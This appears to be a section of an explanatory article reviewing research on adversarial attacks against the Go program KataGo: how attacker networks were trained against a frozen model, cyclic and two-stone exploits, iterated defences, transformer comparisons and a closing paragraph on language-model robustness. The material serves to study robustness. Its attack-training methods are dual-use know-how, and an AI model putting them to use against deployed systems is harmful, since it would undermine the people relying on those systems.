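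KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. In games that KataGo lost to this attack, the estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

More search reduces KataGo's vulnerability but doesn't remove it. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations, and the number of visits is roughly the number of positions it examines. With more than about 128 visits per move, the 2022 network is stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

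### Training an opponent against a frozen program

KataGo learned by self-play, playing against itself and training on the results. Wang and colleagues adapted this procedure to train an attacker. They froze KataGo's weights, had a new network play against it, and trained the new network only on its own moves, so that it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker also searched ahead. At positions in its search where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's network instead of its own to choose a likely reply. The attacker therefore needed to run KataGo's network on positions of its choice, but had no access to the weights or gradients.

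An attacking network that started with random weights would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little. The researchers therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough. After reaching the 2022 version, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The researchers' first attacker won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule about passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the corrected program, which produced the cyclic attack.

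Training the cyclic attacker took at most 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker was also a much smaller network, with about one million parameters. It lost even to amateurs who could not beat KataGo, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged.

Humans can use the same strategy. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and co-author of the attack research, beat KataGo in 2022. Pelrine later won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

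### Defences that learn particular attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions partway through a cyclic attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against a May 2023 version of KataGo and raised its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a longer version of this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). By December 2023, KataGo had trained on attack positions for a year. A new attacker, trained with about 6% as much computation, still beat it in 91% of games at 512 visits.

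This attacker induced KataGo to give away two stones so that it could capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions then blocked the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survived. The attack became much less effective above about 1,000 visits. Cyclic attacks, which unlike this one use a ring, remained more effective, and a separate cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

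KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May 2024, the two-stone attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker, which used a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

They also tried a more systematic defence over nine rounds. In each round, they trained the program against the latest attacker, then trained that attacker against the improved program. The program played 82% of its training games against itself to preserve its general skill. With 16 or more visits, it usually beat the attackers it had already trained against, including those from earlier rounds.

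New attackers still beat the final program. The researchers trained one starting from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet discovered the cyclic strategy, and gave it no access to the intermediate programs. It found its own cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final program. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made some attacks harder. The attacker from the ninth round, which the final program had never trained against, won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

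The program seems to have learned to defeat particular attacks without learning the general rule. To a human, the attacks differed only in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, and the same response works against all of them. Small changes in these details defeated the program again. It had overfit to the training adversary, like the simulated runner in Gleave and colleagues' work.

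The 40-block network learned each new defence quickly and remained clearly superhuman, though slightly weaker than the original KataGo in ordinary play, so a shortage of weights is not the obvious reason it didn't generalise better. The variety of attacks was more limited. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the nine rounds of defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might learn a full defence from a large enough collection of attacks, but they didn't test whether a larger network would generalise better from the same nine.

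### Replacing convolution with a transformer

Another possible explanation was KataGo's reliance on convolution. Each convolutional filter processes a small neighbourhood of the board, so the network might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails when the stones form a large ring. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer had proposed a similar explanation.

A deep convolutional network can use information from the whole board. A standard block contains two layers of 3 × 3 filters, so information can travel two points per block. Ten blocks are enough to cross a 19 × 19 board, and the 2022 network had 40. But sufficient depth doesn't guarantee that training will find a rule that uses the information correctly.

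To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the convolutional blocks with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and uses attention layers to let each patch draw directly on information from every other patch. They trained a 16-layer version only on self-play games between transformers, first using games from smaller versions and then its own. They estimated that with 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

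The original cyclic attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so convolution can't be the sole cause of the weakness.

The transformer's mistake depended on the ring. In one position on an 11 × 11 board, Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

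Self-play remains a likely cause, because the convolutional programs that fell to cyclic attacks were built along similar lines and probably all used it. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot. If neither side can exploit a ring, the games contain little that would correct the mistake. Tseng and colleagues only suspect this, and they allow that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents but didn't test this.

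The transformer was highly vulnerable on 13 × 13 boards, where the distances are shorter, and it misjudged the ring on the 11 × 11 board. Both results count against the explanation that sixteen layers might be too few to analyse a large ring. The researchers conclude that slightly more depth would probably not help, but they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would resist the attack.

The self-play transformer also had unused capacity. A 16-layer transformer with the same number of weights, trained on games from KataGo's stronger convolutional networks, was about 277 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly five games in six against it. This doesn't show that the self-play transformer could have learned to handle rings.

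### Whether any comparison isolates size

The attacked networks differ in size, but also in training time, training data and who attacked them. This table gives the highest win rates reported against each. Parameter counts are in millions, and training computation is in days on a V100 graphics processor.

| Program | Blocks × channels | Parameters | GPU-days | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
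|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 40 × 256 | 46.6 | 21,681 | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 60 × 320 | – | 25,888 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 18 × 384 | 26.4 | 33,482 | 65% | 35% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 18 × 384 | 26.4 | 41,511 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of defence | 40 × 256 | 46.6 | 28,296 | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer | 16 × 384 | 29.2 | 563 | – | 78% at 65,536 |

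The largest network, with 60 blocks, lost least often at 4,096 visits, but this isn't good evidence that size protected it, because it had five months of training on attack positions, which the 2022 network lacked. Results also varied widely between programs of the same size. The two 40-block programs lost 97% and 59% of games at 4,096 visits, and the two 18-block programs lost 35% and 56% at 65,536. The 18-block networks use a different kind of block, so their block count isn't directly comparable with the others.

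KataGo's developers enlarged its network as training went on, which allows another comparison. When Wang and colleagues tested their cyclic attacker on older versions without search, it did well against a 20-block network but poorly against an early one with six blocks and 96 channels. The small network wasn't necessarily more robust, because the attacker had adapted to later versions. An earlier version of the attacker, from when it was training against the six-block network, did poorly against the larger ones. The 20-block and 40-block networks have the same width, 256 channels, but the deeper one had also trained for more than twice as many steps.

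The transformer experiment comes closest to testing depth within one design. Tseng and colleagues increased the network from four layers to eight and then 16, keeping the width at 384. The attackers' win rates fell each time a larger network started from random weights, but rose again quickly as that network learned. Quadrupling the depth didn't remove the weakness. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because each larger network learned from its predecessors' games and then used more search in self-play.

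They also trained a convolutional network with ten blocks and 128 channels in a similar way. It had about three million parameters, a fifth as many as the eight-layer transformer, but reached about the same playing strength. Both designs became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust at the same strength. But the two networks also differ in width, depth and parameter count.

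### A hybrid of convolution and attention

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared two Go networks under more equal conditions. Both had ten blocks and 256 channels and trained for 150,000 steps on the same million games between strong human players. One used only convolutional blocks, while the other used transformer blocks in place of three of them.

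Each network played 720 games against the cyclic attacker of Wang and colleagues, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring of stones. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of the games and the hybrid lost 23.91%. The hybrid also predicted more accurately which stones would survive.

Extra parameters are unlikely to explain the gain, because replacing a convolutional block with a transformer block lowered the parameter count by roughly 0.6 million in the researchers' smaller networks for 9 × 9 Go. The position of the transformer blocks mattered too. Four of these smaller networks had equal parameter counts and the same mix of blocks, including two transformer blocks, one of which was always last. Their win rates in ordinary play against KataGo ranged from 43.9% to 60.8%, depending on where the other transformer block was placed.

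The hybrid's advantage might shrink against an attacker trained to beat it. Ju and colleagues tested it against a fixed attacker that had learned to exploit KataGo. The pure transformer also lost few games to that attacker (2.5% at 512 visits), but it lost 78% to a retrained one even with far more search. The transformer's games also didn't start with a ring already on the board, as the hybrid's did.

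The same experiment suggests that self-play may not be the only cause of the weakness. The convolutional network had learned from human games, yet it lost most of its games from positions with a ring. Some of these losses may be due to its lower general skill, as it was only slightly stronger than a group of early ten-block KataGo networks. But if large rings are also rare in human games, both kinds of training may fail because they provide too few examples of how such positions end.

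In 2026, KataGo's developers added support for transformers, which they consider generally much stronger than its convolutional networks for the same amount of computation. Training attackers against these networks would provide a better test than using the transformer of Tseng and colleagues, which was trained with less than 3% of the computation used for the 2022 KataGo network.

### Language models of different sizes

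Researchers have compared a much wider range of sizes in language models, but larger models don't reliably resist attacks better. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks, by adding text chosen to cause mistakes. Without safety training, larger models were often more robust on some tasks but no better, or worse, on others. Adversarial training helped at every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. These trends can't be attributed to width or depth alone, because larger language models are usually both wider and deeper. Comparisons between released models are even harder to interpret, since developers often change the data and the safety training along with the size.
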